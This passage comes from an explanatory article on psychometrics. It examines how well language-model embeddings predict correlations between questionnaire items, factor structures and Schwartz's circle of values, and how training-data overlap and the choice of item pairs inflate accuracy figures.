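In its simplest form, the adjustment divides the raw accuracy by this ceiling, so .56 becomes .59. The adjusted figure estimates how well wording predicts the correlations in the population. To estimate how well wording will predict the correlation table from another 400 respondents, a researcher would use the raw figure.

### How much evidence 1,225 pairs contain

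The 87,153 pairs in the pilot come from only 418 items, so they are not independent. In the 50-item personality inventory, for example, "I am the life of the party" occurs in 49 of the 1,225 pairs, and a model that represents this sentence badly could get up to 49 predictions wrong. A margin of error that treats the pairs as independent will therefore be too narrow.

Yanitski and Westbury found an accuracy of .456 with unadjusted embeddings in that inventory. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about .41 to .50, but the interval they report, .34 to .58, is more than twice as wide. By contrast, Hommel and Arslan report an interval of .70 to .72 for one set of 6,832 pairs in their pilot, which is what the standard formula gives for 6,832 independent cases. Their estimate of .71 may be sound, but a different selection of items could easily have moved it by more than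 .01.

### Why scales are easier to predict than items

A scale score combines the answers to several items, so the correlation between two scales with five items each rests on 25 pairs of items. Averaging lets some of the errors in these pairs cancel. To see how much, split the error *e* in the prediction for a pair of items into two parts,

*e* = *s* + *d*,

where *s* is the same for all 25 pairs between the two scales and *d* varies independently from pair to pair. In the average over the 25 pairs, the variance of the error is

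var(*s*) + var(*d*) / 25.

If the variance of the response correlations is set to 1, predictions with an accuracy of .59 account for .35 of it and errors for the remaining .65. We can assume for simplicity that the predictable part is the same for all 25 pairs, so averaging doesn't change it. If the errors had no shared part, averaging would shrink their variance to .65 / 25 = .026, and the accuracy for scales would be √(.35 / .376), or .96. Hommel and Arslan found .84, which requires a little under a fifth of the error variance to be shared.

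Averaging removes errors caused by the quirks of individual items, such as an odd word or a stray "I often", but not errors shared across pairs. For example, the wording doesn't reflect the link between insomnia and physical complaints, so the prediction is too low for all 25 pairs and for their average. The errors that remain after averaging therefore come largely from links in people's answers that the wording doesn't reflect.

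Unlike the accuracy for items, the accuracy for scales also depends on human decisions about which items belong together and which ones to reverse in the scoring key. A model that had to group the items itself would have a harder task.

### Pairs the model has learned from

A model can be much more accurate on the pairs of items it was trained on than on others. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) fine-tuned an embedding model on 200,000 pairs of personality items. They then compared its predictions with people's answers to five inventories, each completed by between 15,017 and 546,403 Americans. The accuracy for pairs of items averaged .96 for items in the training data and .64 for items outside it.

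All 89,021 item pairs in the five inventories were among the 200,000 pairs used to train the model. The higher figure therefore mainly shows that the model could reproduce what it had learned, and only the .64 is evidence of how well it predicts.

Wulff and Mata's figure is also not directly comparable with Hommel and Arslan's .59, because Wulff and Mata compared their predictions with the absolute values of the response correlations. Hommel and Arslan's model had to predict the sign of each correlation as well as its size.

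Dropping the sign also makes the average error look small. Wulff and Mata give errors of around .07 for new items, compared with .17 in the preregistered test. But absolute correlations cannot fall below zero, and in a broad inventory most of them are close to it, so predicting the same small positive number for every pair will rarely be far off. It is fairer to measure how much the predictions improve on that strategy. With an accuracy of *r*, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error, after the best rescaling of the predictions) is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from predicting the average correlation for every pair.

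| Test | Accuracy | Shared variance | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hommel and Arslan, new items | .59 | 35% | 19% |
| Wulff and Mata, new items, unsigned | .64 | 41% | 23% |
| Hommel and Arslan, scales | .84 | 71% | 46% |
| Arnulf and colleagues, leadership items, weights fitted to the same data | .89 | 79% | 54% |
| Wulff and Mata, training items, unsigned | .96 | 92% | 72% |

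An accuracy of .59 thus cuts the typical error by only a fifth. It is still much better than one early result from an embedding model with no training on answers. Hommel and Arslan report that in 2023 Wulff and Mata tested an off-the-shelf OpenAI model and found an accuracy of .22, or about 5% shared variance. Yanitski and Westbury got .456 from a newer off-the-shelf model, but on a single inventory with five clearly distinct traits, which is probably an easy case.

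Averaging items into scales did not improve Wulff and Mata's predictions. Their accuracy for new scales was .63, almost the same as for items. Perhaps most of their errors were shared by the items in a scale, so averaging did not cancel them. Two of the five inventories also have only five scales each, which gives ten pairs of scales, too few for a stable correlation. The pairs of items may also have included many from the same scale, which are easy to predict.

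### Same scale or different scale

In the invented example, the accuracy of .98 comes entirely from the two pairs that belong together, the two mood items and the two party items. If we correlate the predictions with the answers for only the other four pairs, which each link a mood item with a party item, the accuracy is −.84. Among these four, the more similar pairs tended to have lower response correlations.

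The same can happen in an inventory of realistic size. An inventory of 50 items in five scales of ten has 225 pairs of items within scales and 1,000 between them. If response correlations average .40 within scales and .05 between them, with a standard deviation of .10 in each group, then predicting 1 for every pair within a scale and 0 for every other pair gives an accuracy of .80. This prediction uses no information about the items except which scale they belong to.

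A model that only sorts items by topic could therefore score well, and embeddings are good at sorting by topic. Wulff and Mata checked whether the items of each scale were clearly more similar to one another than to items from other scales of the same inventory. For new items, this was true of 79% of the scales. This is useful to someone writing a questionnaire, but it also means that any accuracy calculated over all the item pairs in an inventory partly reflects how well the model recovers the categories its writers had in mind.

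In 2014, Arnulf and colleagues reported regressions on wording alone and on wording and scale membership together. A regression on scale membership alone would make the results easier to interpret by showing how much wording adds to it. Correlations between scales are a better test because they exclude all pairs of items within the same scale. This makes the .84 in the preregistered test more convincing than its size alone would.

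*Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* avoids the problem by predicting links between two different questionnaires. In this 2026 study, 502 German speakers, mostly young women, had answered the NEO-FFI and a short inventory of traits that psychiatrists use to describe personality disorders. Pairing each of the five NEO-FFI traits with each of the six in the inventory gives 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers averaged the similarity scores of the item pairs and the absolute correlations between people's answers to them, and tested whether average similarity predicted average correlation.

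Twelve cross-encoders, which process both items together, explained between 0.2% and 37% of the variance. A bi-encoder explained 49%, the highest value in the study, while a cross-encoder built on the same base model explained under 1%. Nine of the twelve cross-encoders did better with English translations of the items than with the German text the respondents had read, presumably because most of these models were trained mainly on English.

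The answers were the same in every analysis, so the differences in accuracy come from the text models and the language of the items. One low figure is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, including the 0.4% from 2014, which concerned the same personality inventory. A high figure is also somewhat suspect if it is the best of 30 analyses of 30 data points. But eight of the twelve cross-encoders gave statistically significant results on the German items, and greater distance in meaning went with weaker correlations in all twelve. Wording does seem to carry information about links between questionnaires, though how much is quite uncertain.

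### Models against human judges

People can also predict response correlations from the wording of items. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, had 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields do so. Each of them saw about 30 pairs, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged", and set a slider between −1 and 1. The same 249 pairs went to two general language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and to PersonalityMap, a network trained on 992,003 pairs of items with known response correlations. (PersonalityMap is a product of Spark Wave, a company to which at least one of the paper's authors belongs.)

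| Judge | Average error of an individual judge or run | Accuracy of the median prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | .29 | .88 |
| Academics | .20 | .90 |
| GPT-4o | .14 | .78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .11 | .80 |
| PersonalityMap | .07 | .91 |

The models were more accurate than most individual people. GPT-4o had a smaller average error than about 70% of the academics, and Claude 3 Opus than about 95%. But both groups of people did better than the two language models in the last column, where each human figure is based on the median of at least 16 judgments per pair. (PersonalityMap makes a single prediction, so it has no median.) Both language models date from the first half of 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

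The columns differ because accuracy measures how well the guesses follow the pattern of the true correlations, while average error measures how far the guesses are from them. If the true correlations are .3, 0 and −.3, someone who guesses .9, 0 and −.9 has an accuracy of 1 and an average error of .4. Someone who guesses 0, .1 and −.1 halves the error but has an accuracy of only .5. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that language models are well calibrated to the usual size of correlations between personality items, whereas a crowd of people is better at judging which pairs are more closely related than others. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer argued that the pattern deserves more weight than the size of the error. Answers to self-report questionnaires share biases that inflate their correlations, so a model could get the size of the correlations right by reproducing those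 biases.

By that standard, laypeople's median predictions were almost as accurate as those of academics with psychological training, so the knowledge this task requires seems to be widely shared. It may come from understanding language, from experience of people, or from both. A layperson may recognise that two sentences mean nearly the same thing, or may remember that the loudest people at parties also tend to start arguments.

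None of the accuracies in the table should be compared with the .59 for new items. Schoenegger and colleagues chose their pairs so that a third had correlations below −.2, a third above .2 and a third in between. In an ordinary questionnaire, most correlations are close to zero. For well-calibrated predictions,

accuracy = √(1 − variance of the errors / variance of the response correlations).

Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of .15. If the response correlations have a standard deviation of .18, the accuracy is .55. If a researcher picks pairs whose response correlations have a standard deviation of .30, the same errors give an accuracy of .87, even though the predictions are no better. The study's purpose was to compare judges who saw the same pairs, and the choice of pairs doesn't affect those comparisons.

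### Whether the model has seen the questionnaire before

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested SurveyBot3000, which did about as well as PersonalityMap. But its training data included answers to the inventory that the 249 pairs came from, so nobody can tell whether it predicted the correlations or had already learned them from those answers. This risk is harder to assess for the two general language models. The inventory is public and may have been in their training text, but Schoenegger and colleagues could not find the individual correlations published anywhere.

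A published questionnaire can improve a model's predictions even if the model was never trained on its statistics. A web page that lists the items under headings such as "Extraversion" shows which of them belong together, and the invented inventory of 50 items showed that this alone can produce high accuracy. Hommel and Arslan consider it likely that OpenAI's models had picked up questionnaire items in this way from online studies and item collections. Their preregistration guarantees that the answers did not yet exist when the model made its predictions, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the items were new to the underlying language model, whose training data was 160 gigabytes of English text, partly from the web.

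Keeping the test items out of the fine-tuning data is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because personality questionnaires contain many near-paraphrases. A model that has learned how people who "get upset easily" answer other items already has most of the information it needs to predict answers to "I get irritated easily", even if that exact sentence never occurred in training.

Researchers can avoid published questionnaires by writing new ones, and a group at the Hebrew University had GPT-4 do this. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy published the study, *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, in iScience in 2026, as The Jerusalem Post reports. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and another from an astrology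 textbook that assigns character traits to the signs of the zodiac. It then estimated how the items would relate to one another and the average answer to each. After that, 600 people filled in both questionnaires.

The estimated relations between items had an accuracy of .74 for the psychiatric questionnaire and .69 for the astrological one, or 55% and 48% shared variance. No one had published a scoring key for these items, so GPT-4 could not have reproduced one from its training data. But these items may have been easier to predict than others, because GPT-4 wrote them and both source texts are full of familiar descriptions of character.

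GPT-4's estimates of the average answers had an accuracy of .71 for the psychiatric items and .85 for the astrological ones. It could not have made these estimates from similarity of meaning, which doesn't indicate how many people agree with a statement. It must have used other regularities in its training text, such as how people usually describe themselves, and it may have used them to predict the relations between items too. Its .74 for those relations is therefore not a measure of what semantic similarity alone can predict.

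The similar results for psychiatry and astrology make sense because the meaning of an item doesn't depend on where the idea for it came from. People will answer "I like to be the centre of attention" consistently with other sentences about attention, whether the idea came from a clinician or a horoscope. GPT-4 even produced personality-style items from the manual for a Bosch oven, although many of the items from unrelated sources were weak. Accurately predicting how items relate to each other therefore doesn't support the theory behind them. In people's answers, the astrological items formed broader groups that resembled the familiar personality traits, rather than the groups that the elements of the zodiac would require.

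## Extracting factors from wording and comparing them with factors from answers

A model can predict the correlations between items quite accurately and still get the factors wrong. The invented inventory has five scales of ten items, and its response correlations average .40 within scales and .05 between them. A model that sorts every pair of items correctly into "same scale" or "different scale" has an accuracy of .80. If it treats two of the scales as one, it gets 100 of the 1,225 pairs wrong, and its accuracy falls to .64. That is still higher than the .59 in Hommel and Arslan's preregistered test, but a factor analysis of these predictions would produce four factors instead of five.

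If the model instead made its 100 errors on pairs scattered across the whole inventory, its accuracy would still be .64, but the five factors would still emerge. Accuracy depends on the number and size of the errors, while the factors also depend on whether the errors are concentrated in one part of the inventory.

This happens with real data too. In Yanitski and Westbury's comparison, the cross-encoder that scores contradictions predicted the response correlations best, with an accuracy of .561 compared with .456 for plain embeddings, but its factors least resembled those in people's answers. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of loadings, its factors averaged .286 and those from plain embeddings averaged .744. Some of that gap may come from the repair that the cross-encoder's matrix needed before factoring.

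After computing a table of similarities between items, a researcher has to choose the number of factors, extract and rotate them, match each one to a factor from the answers, and measure how similar the two are. Several of these steps require a decision, which the researcher can base on either the similarities or the theory behind the questionnaire. If the researcher uses the theory to set the number of factors and decide which items belong to each, finding the expected structure is much weaker evidence that the wording predicts it.

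### Choosing the number of factors

A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation in the matrix the factor accounts for. With 50 items, the eigenvalues add up to 50, so a factor with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variation than a single item contributes. For the 50-item personality inventory, Yanitski and Westbury found that the six largest eigenvalues were 29.63, 1.92, 1.74, 1.48, 1.27 and 1.01. The first is so large because all the items are fairly similar to one another, even those on unrelated topics.

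The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which gives six factors here, though the sixth exceeds 1 by only .01. Parallel analysis, which is stricter, compares each eigenvalue with the corresponding one from random data and keeps factors until it reaches an eigenvalue no larger than chance would produce. Since a similarity matrix has no respondents, Yanitski and Westbury used random embeddings as the random data and found five factors.

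The result of parallel analysis depends partly on how long the embeddings are. For *n* random embeddings of *d* numbers each, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

(1 + √(*n* / *d*))²,

which is 1.23 for 50 items and 4,096 numbers but 1.49 for 50 items and 1,024 numbers. A model with longer embeddings therefore has a lower threshold, and more factors can pass it even if the similarities stay exactly the same. The comparison is also rather easy to pass, because random embeddings have cosines near zero and real sentences don't.

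Yanitski and Westbury applied five criteria to embeddings from three sizes of the same model:

| Criterion | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Kaiser rule | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total entropy fit index | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Exploratory graph analysis treats the items as a network and counts the communities of closely connected items. The total entropy fit index measures how cleanly a set of factors divides the items. For the largest model, five and six factors are tied as the most common result, and the software breaks ties in favour of the smaller number. Six is counted twice in this tie, because the empirical Kaiser criterion reduces to the ordinary Kaiser rule for this matrix. For the two smaller models, six is the most common result even if we count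 the two Kaiser rules as one.

Yanitski and Westbury chose the largest model for their main analysis because only its embeddings led to five factors, the number that the inventory's authors intended. That is reasonable for demonstrating software on a well-known inventory, but it means that the similarities alone did not determine the number of factors. Someone with a new questionnaire would not know which size of model to use.

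The number of factors extracted from the answers also depended partly on convention. Parallel analysis keeps factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data, and with 874,434 respondents the random eigenvalues are so close to zero that even tiny factors exceed them. The analysis suggested ten factors, but Yanitski and Westbury extracted five because that is the established number for this inventory.

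Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensional Structure in Generative Psychometrics*, used simulations to compare methods for choosing the number of dimensions. They had a language model write items for six facets (narrower traits) belonging to two broad personality domains, so the intended structure was known. The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis, both applied to principal components, severely overestimated the number of dimensions. According to Yanitski and Westbury, both were wrong in all 500 simulated item pools, while exploratory graph analysis found the right number in 43.4% of them.

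The network method recovered the facets almost perfectly once Garrido and colleagues had removed redundant and unstable items. Near-paraphrases probably cause many of the errors, since a few items that say the same thing form a tight cluster that can easily be counted as an extra dimension. The method was not given the number of facets, so this is good evidence that wording alone can reveal a structure. But the items were written by a language model asked to cover six facets, and it may well keep facets further apart than human authors do. The study also used only one embedding model.

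Golino (2026), in *Optimizing the Landscape of LLM Embeddings with Dynamic Exploratory Graph Analysis*, suggests that only some of an embedding's numbers may hold the information about structure. Yanitski and Westbury tested this by keeping only the first part of each embedding, at 148 different lengths. They scored how well the communities of items matched the five domains, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. The match was .454 with all 4,096 numbers and .704 with the first 1,431. However, their rule for choosing the length gave agreement with the domains a weight of 70%, so the search favored lengths that produced a better match. A researcher without a theory could not have used that rule, because it requires knowing the domains in advance.

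### Extraction and rotation

Once the number of factors is fixed, extraction finds the loadings. Yanitski and Westbury chose the loadings that brought the implied similarities as close as possible to the observed ones. The typical difference was .032, well within the limit of about .08 that researchers usually apply to factor models of people's answers. But five factors fitted random embeddings even better, with differences of .012 to .013, because the similarities between random embeddings are near zero and leave the factors almost nothing to reproduce. So we can't use this fit statistic to decide whether the factors mean anything.

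Extraction does not determine the orientation of the factor axes. If two items have the loadings (.80, .00) and (.00, .80) on two uncorrelated factors, their implied correlation is .80 × .00 + .00 × .80 = 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the loadings become (.57, .57) and (−.57, .57), and the implied correlation is −.32 + .32, which is also 0. The two solutions fit equally well, although each item loads on only one factor in the first and on both factors in the second.

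Researchers usually prefer the rotation in which each item loads strongly on as few factors as possible, because it is the easiest to interpret. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Yanitski and Westbury used an oblique one, and their wording-based factors correlated between .40 and .69, presumably because all the items share a general similarity. Neither kind requires the researcher to specify in advance which items belong together, but a target rotation does, because it turns the factors to match a chosen pattern of loadings as closely as possible.

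### The congruence coefficient

The extracted factors come in no particular order, so the researcher has to find out which wording-based factor corresponds to which response-based factor. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the loadings of the *n* items on one factor and μ₁, …, μₙ are their loadings on the other, it is

φ = (λ₁μ₁ + … + λₙμₙ) / √((λ₁² + … + λₙ²) × (μ₁² + … + μₙ²)).

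This is the cosine formula applied to two columns of loadings instead of two embeddings. The example below uses four real items with invented loadings.

| Item | Wording-based factor | Extraversion in answers | Agreeableness in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am the life of the party" | .50 | .80 | .00 |
| "I feel comfortable around people" | .60 | .70 | .10 |
| "I make people feel at ease" | .60 | .20 | .60 |
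| "I sympathize with others' feelings" | .30 | .00 | .80 |

The congruence of the wording-based factor with extraversion is

(.40 + .42 + .12 + .00) / (1.03 × 1.08) = .84,

and with agreeableness it is

(.00 + .06 + .36 + .24) / (1.03 × 1.00) = .64.

The researcher would match the factor to extraversion, since .84 is the higher value. But .64 is high for a match with a different factor, and readers would miss this if a report gave only the best match.

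Halving all the loadings on one factor doesn't change φ, so φ depends only on the pattern of the loadings, not their overall size. Reversing all their signs changes φ to −φ. Because the sign of a whole factor is arbitrary, researchers match factors by the absolute value of φ.

Unlike a correlation, φ doesn't subtract the average loading first, so it tends to be high for factors on which every item loads. If four items load .6, .7, .6 and .7 on one factor and .7, .6, .7 and .6 on the other, the correlation between the two columns is −1, but φ is .99. The congruence of .97 for a general factor in the Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms is therefore easier to reach than the same value for a narrow factor.

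Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge proposed in 2006 that values from .85 to .94 indicate fair similarity, and that above .95 one can treat two factors as equal. They derived these limits from the ratings of experienced factor analysts, who looked at patterns of 15 or 20 loadings and often disagreed. The limits are only a rough guide for 50 items.

### Three familiar factors and two blends

People's answers to the 50-item inventory give five very clean factors, with every item loading highest on the factor for its own domain. The wording gives a more mixed result. The table shows, for each of Yanitski and Westbury's wording-based factors, how many items from each domain load highest on it and how congruent it is with the best-matching factor from the answers.

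| Wording-based factor | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Best match in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Openness, .92 |
| Conscientiousness | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Conscientiousness, .84 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Neuroticism, .80 |
| Sociability and warmth | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Extraversion, .64 |
| Lacking something | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Agreeableness, .52 |

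Only openness reaches the range of fair similarity, though conscientiousness comes very close. The average of .744 is a poor summary, because two of the five factors are not recognisable as the intended ones.

The factor for sociability and warmth combines "I feel comfortable around people", an extraversion item, with "I make people feel at ease", an agreeableness item. Its congruence with agreeableness is .52, the same as that of the factor matched to agreeableness. The latter consists entirely of reverse-keyed items, such as "I am not really interested in others". It was matched to agreeableness mostly by elimination, and its congruence with extraversion is not much lower, at .41.

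If these 50 items were new, a researcher who had only their wording would probably conclude that being outgoing and being kind are one trait, and that a lack of interest in talking, other people and abstract ideas is another. "I feel others' emotions" has its highest loading on the neuroticism factor, presumably because it mentions emotions, so the researcher might also decide that empathy is a form of emotional instability and move the item to that scale. All of these conclusions would be wrong for the people who answered the inventory. The usual diagnostics would have given little warning, since the software rated the matrix "marvelous" for factor analysis and the remaining errors "good".

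Shortening the questionnaire could worsen the match between factors and domains. When Yanitski and Westbury kept only the five most typical items of each of the five domains, 25 in all, parallel analysis gave only three factors. Neuroticism had its own factor, conscientiousness shared one with openness, and extraversion shared one with agreeableness.

Yanitski and Westbury cite two earlier studies, by Casella and colleagues (2024) and Milano and colleagues (2025), that also found that extraversion and agreeableness overlap in meaning. The blend therefore does not seem to be specific to one embedding model. Both groups note that the traits are also related in people's answers, so the wording may exaggerate a real connection, perhaps because English describes sociable people and warm people in much the same terms.

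The model blended items from different domains, which it would not have done if it had simply reproduced the published scoring key. We still can't rule out that it had learned the part of the key for the three domains that were recovered well.

The wording-based factors still matched the five domains better than chance. On the scale from 0 to 1 for matching groupings, they scored .527, while the best of 1,000 random shuffles of the domain labels scored .292. When Yanitski and Westbury extracted five factors from each size of model, the middle one scored highest, at .693, even though its embeddings had pointed to six factors. The model whose embeddings had pointed to the right number, five, sorted the items less well. On a second questionnaire, which measures depression, anxiety and stress, the largest model separated all three scales, while the smallest merged two of them. The factor structure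 found in the wording thus depends quite heavily on which model is used.

### When researchers supply the structure

Guenole, D'Urso and colleagues (2024) called the factor analysis of similarities "pseudo-factor analysis" in *Pseudo Factor Analysis of Language Embedding Similarity Matrices*. In a 2025 study, Guenole and colleagues applied it to two long personality inventories, one designed to measure five traits and the other six. According to Yanitski and Westbury, they largely recovered the expected factors. The loadings correlated substantially with those from people's answers, but the congruence was often below .85, the threshold for fair similarity.

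These analyses relied on the theory in three ways. Guenole and colleagues combined the items of each facet into one embedding, so they had to know which facet each item belonged to. They extracted as many factors as the theory specifies. They then used an oblique rotation towards the theoretical pattern. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* calls oblique rotation "rather permissive" in this setting.

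Rotating factors toward a target can make an ambiguous solution look much tidier, but it can't turn just any matrix into the expected pattern. An oblique rotation of five factors has 20 numbers to adjust, while the five-trait inventory has 30 facets and therefore 150 loadings. Target rotation can show that the similarities are compatible with the five expected factors, but a researcher with a new questionnaire wants to know which factors are there, which is a question for an analysis without a target.

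*Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) gave a clustering algorithm a smaller hint, only the number of categories to form. The study used 43 questionnaires, each with two to six categories of items, and obtained the similarity of every pair of items from a language model. With similarity ratings from GPT-4, the algorithm placed 66.2% of the items in the right category, compared with 31.9% for random assignment. An older embedding model from OpenAI did about as well.

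Milano and colleagues analysed four scales with principal components, which resemble factors. Yanitski and Westbury report that, on average, over 70% of the items written to measure one construct loaded most strongly on the same component. The loadings also correlated with those from people's answers. The theory is used only to score the result, so the 70% figure is better evidence than a rotation towards a target would be. But the figure alone wouldn't show whether two constructs had merged. Yanitski and Westbury's 25-item version would score 100%, because each domain's items all loaded most strongly on a single factor, even though there were only three factors for five domains.

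### Testing a proposed structure before anyone answers

A researcher who already has a theory may only want to know whether the structure it proposes is plausible. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and tests whether the matrix is compatible with that. Feraco and Toffalini (2025), in *SEMbeddings*, ran such tests on a 96-item questionnaire that measures 24 character strengths, such as fairness and curiosity, with four items each. They compared the results with the answers of 31,697 people. Across all pairs of items, the similarities correlated .67 with the correlations between people's answers.

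For each strength, Feraco and Toffalini tested whether a single factor could account for its four items. They judged the fit by four standard statistics and counted a model as failing if at least two of them were poor. (The statistics require a sample size, which a similarity matrix doesn't have, so they entered 10,000.)

| | Fits the answers | Does not fit the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the wording | 11 | 0 |
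| Does not fit the wording | 7 | 6 |

Every model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers. Of the 13 models that did not fit the wording, about half still fitted the answers, two of them only just.

To see how this can happen, consider what a single factor requires. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so for items 1 to 4

*r*(1, 2) × *r*(3, 4) = *r*(1, 3) × *r*(2, 4),

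because both sides equal the product of all four loadings. Two of the gratitude items are "I have been richly blessed in my life" and "At least once a day, I stop and count my blessings". They share a word and an image, so their embeddings are especially close. If their similarity is .70 and all the others are .50, one side is .70 × .50 = .35 and the other is .50 × .50 = .25, and no single factor can produce both. If grateful people tend to agree with all four items about equally, the response correlations will be much more even, and one factor will do. In fact, one factor fitted the answers to the gratitude items almost perfectly.

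Wording can therefore make a scale look more divided than it is, because near-paraphrases stand out more in the text than in the answers. It could also make a scale look less divided than it is, if the items were evenly similar in meaning but people's answers to them formed separate clusters. This could happen when two complaints share a physical cause that the wording doesn't mention, but it didn't happen in these 24 scales.

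Eighteen of the 24 models fitted the answers, so a model chosen at random would have had a 75% chance of fitting them. If fitting the wording were unrelated to fitting the answers, all 11 models that fitted the wording would also fit the answers only about 1.3% of the time. So the result is probably not luck. But 11 models are too few to show that models that fit the wording rarely fail on the answers. Even if 24% of such models failed, all 11 would still fit about one time in 20. The scales also all came from one questionnaire and had only four items each.

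Another reason for caution is that Feraco and Toffalini used an embedding model that Wulff and Mata had fine-tuned on response correlations between personality items. Their "wording" matrix therefore already contained some information about how people answer, and a model without this fine-tuning might do worse.

When a strength fails on the wording, the researcher learns more by looking at which items caused the failure. Of the six strengths that failed on both the wording and the answers, four had the same problematic pairs of items in both. One of the pairs for fairness, which any careful editor would also have spotted, was "I always treat people fairly whether I like them or not" and "Even if I do not like someone, I treat him or her fairly".

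Feraco and Toffalini also tested 276 deliberately wrong models, each of which forced the items of two different strengths onto one factor. Nearly all the fit statistics were poor, for both the wording and the answers. Wording apparently distinguishes well between two groups of four items about different things. The blend of extraversion and agreeableness is a harder case because the items in both domains are about dealing with other people.

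### Letting answers correct the wording

A researcher with a small sample can combine the wording with the answers. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) use the wording as a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is what one expects before seeing the data. They factor the similarities, rotate the result towards the researcher's proposed assignment of items to factors, and convert it into an expected loading for each item, which people's answers then shift. A typical item starts with an expected loading of about .60 on its assigned factor, with a standard deviation of .15.

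In the simplest case, the updated loading is an average of the expected and observed loadings, each weighted by its precision (1 divided by the square of its uncertainty). With enough respondents, the wording has little effect. For example, if the loading expected from the wording is .60 and the loading observed in 50 respondents is .30, both with an uncertainty of .15, the updated loading is .45. If the .30 comes from 500 respondents instead, it has ten times the weight of the expected loading, and the updated loading is (.60 + 10 × .30) / 11 = .33.

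Feng and colleagues tested this on a survey of 617 people connected with industrial parks and on two large public surveys. With 50 respondents, the method estimated the loadings as precisely as a conventional analysis with 70 to 82. Precision alone is a weak argument for the method, because the prior in the example above would reduce the uncertainty from .15 to .11 even if the expected loading were completely wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore compare their priors with others that are equally tight. They also report that the method's estimates had smaller errors than those of the conventional analysis in the two public surveys, where the loadings could be checked against the full samples.

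In the models that Feng and colleagues fitted to small samples, however, each item could load only on the factor the researcher had assigned it to, and that loading could not be negative. The conventional analysis they used for comparison had the same restrictions. The answers could therefore show that an item reflects its factor only weakly, but not that it belongs to a different factor.

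## Value questionnaires: Schwartz's circle from text

Psychologists usually design personality inventories so that each item reflects one factor. The most widely cited theory of human values predicts instead that values form a circle, with each blending into the next. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist who published the theory in 1992, defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations and vary in importance from person to person. He traces them to three things every society has to manage: the biological needs of individuals, cooperation between people, and the survival of the group.

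Two values are neighbours on the circle if a single action can serve both, and opposites if pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other. Someone who spends the evening helping a colleague with her job application acts on benevolence, but can't spend the same evening on an application of his own, which would serve achievement. Values a quarter of the way round from each other, such as benevolence and stimulation, have little to do with each other. Schwartz's original ten values fall into four groups, which follow one another around the circle in this order:

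| Group | Values | Concerned with | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of other people and of nature | Self-enhancement |
| Conservation | Conformity, tradition, security | Rules, customs, safety | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status, control, success | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction | Pleasure, novelty, independence | Conservation |

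Hedonism lies on the border between self-enhancement and openness to change. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, compare the circle of values to a colour circle, which people can divide into as many wedges as they need. They note that the theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them. Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the circle into 19 narrower values. They split universalism, for example, into concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance. The answers of 6,059 people from ten countries largely supported the predicted order.

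The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures these 19 values with three items each. Each of its 57 items describes a person, as in "It is important to him to form his views independently", and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) analysed the answers of 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the 49 cultural groups, and two more in most of them. An older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists abstract values such as "freedom" and "wealth", and respondents rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives.

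### Drawing a circle from correlations

Factor analysis is poorly suited to a circular structure. The usual rotations work well when items form clusters with gaps between them, but values lie all the way around the circle, so no rotation stands out as the right one.

Multidimensional scaling draws a map instead. It starts from a table of dissimilarities and moves points around on a plane until the distances between them match the table as well as possible. One common way to turn a correlation *r* into a dissimilarity is

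*d* = √(1 − *r*).

On an ideal circle, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Values at right angles have a correlation of 0 and a dissimilarity of 1, while opposite values have a correlation of −1 and a dissimilarity of 1.41. These are the side and the diagonal of a square, so four evenly spaced values fit exactly on a flat map. If opposite values also had a correlation of 0, all six distances between the four values would be 1. The values would then form a pyramid, which no flat map can show without distortion.

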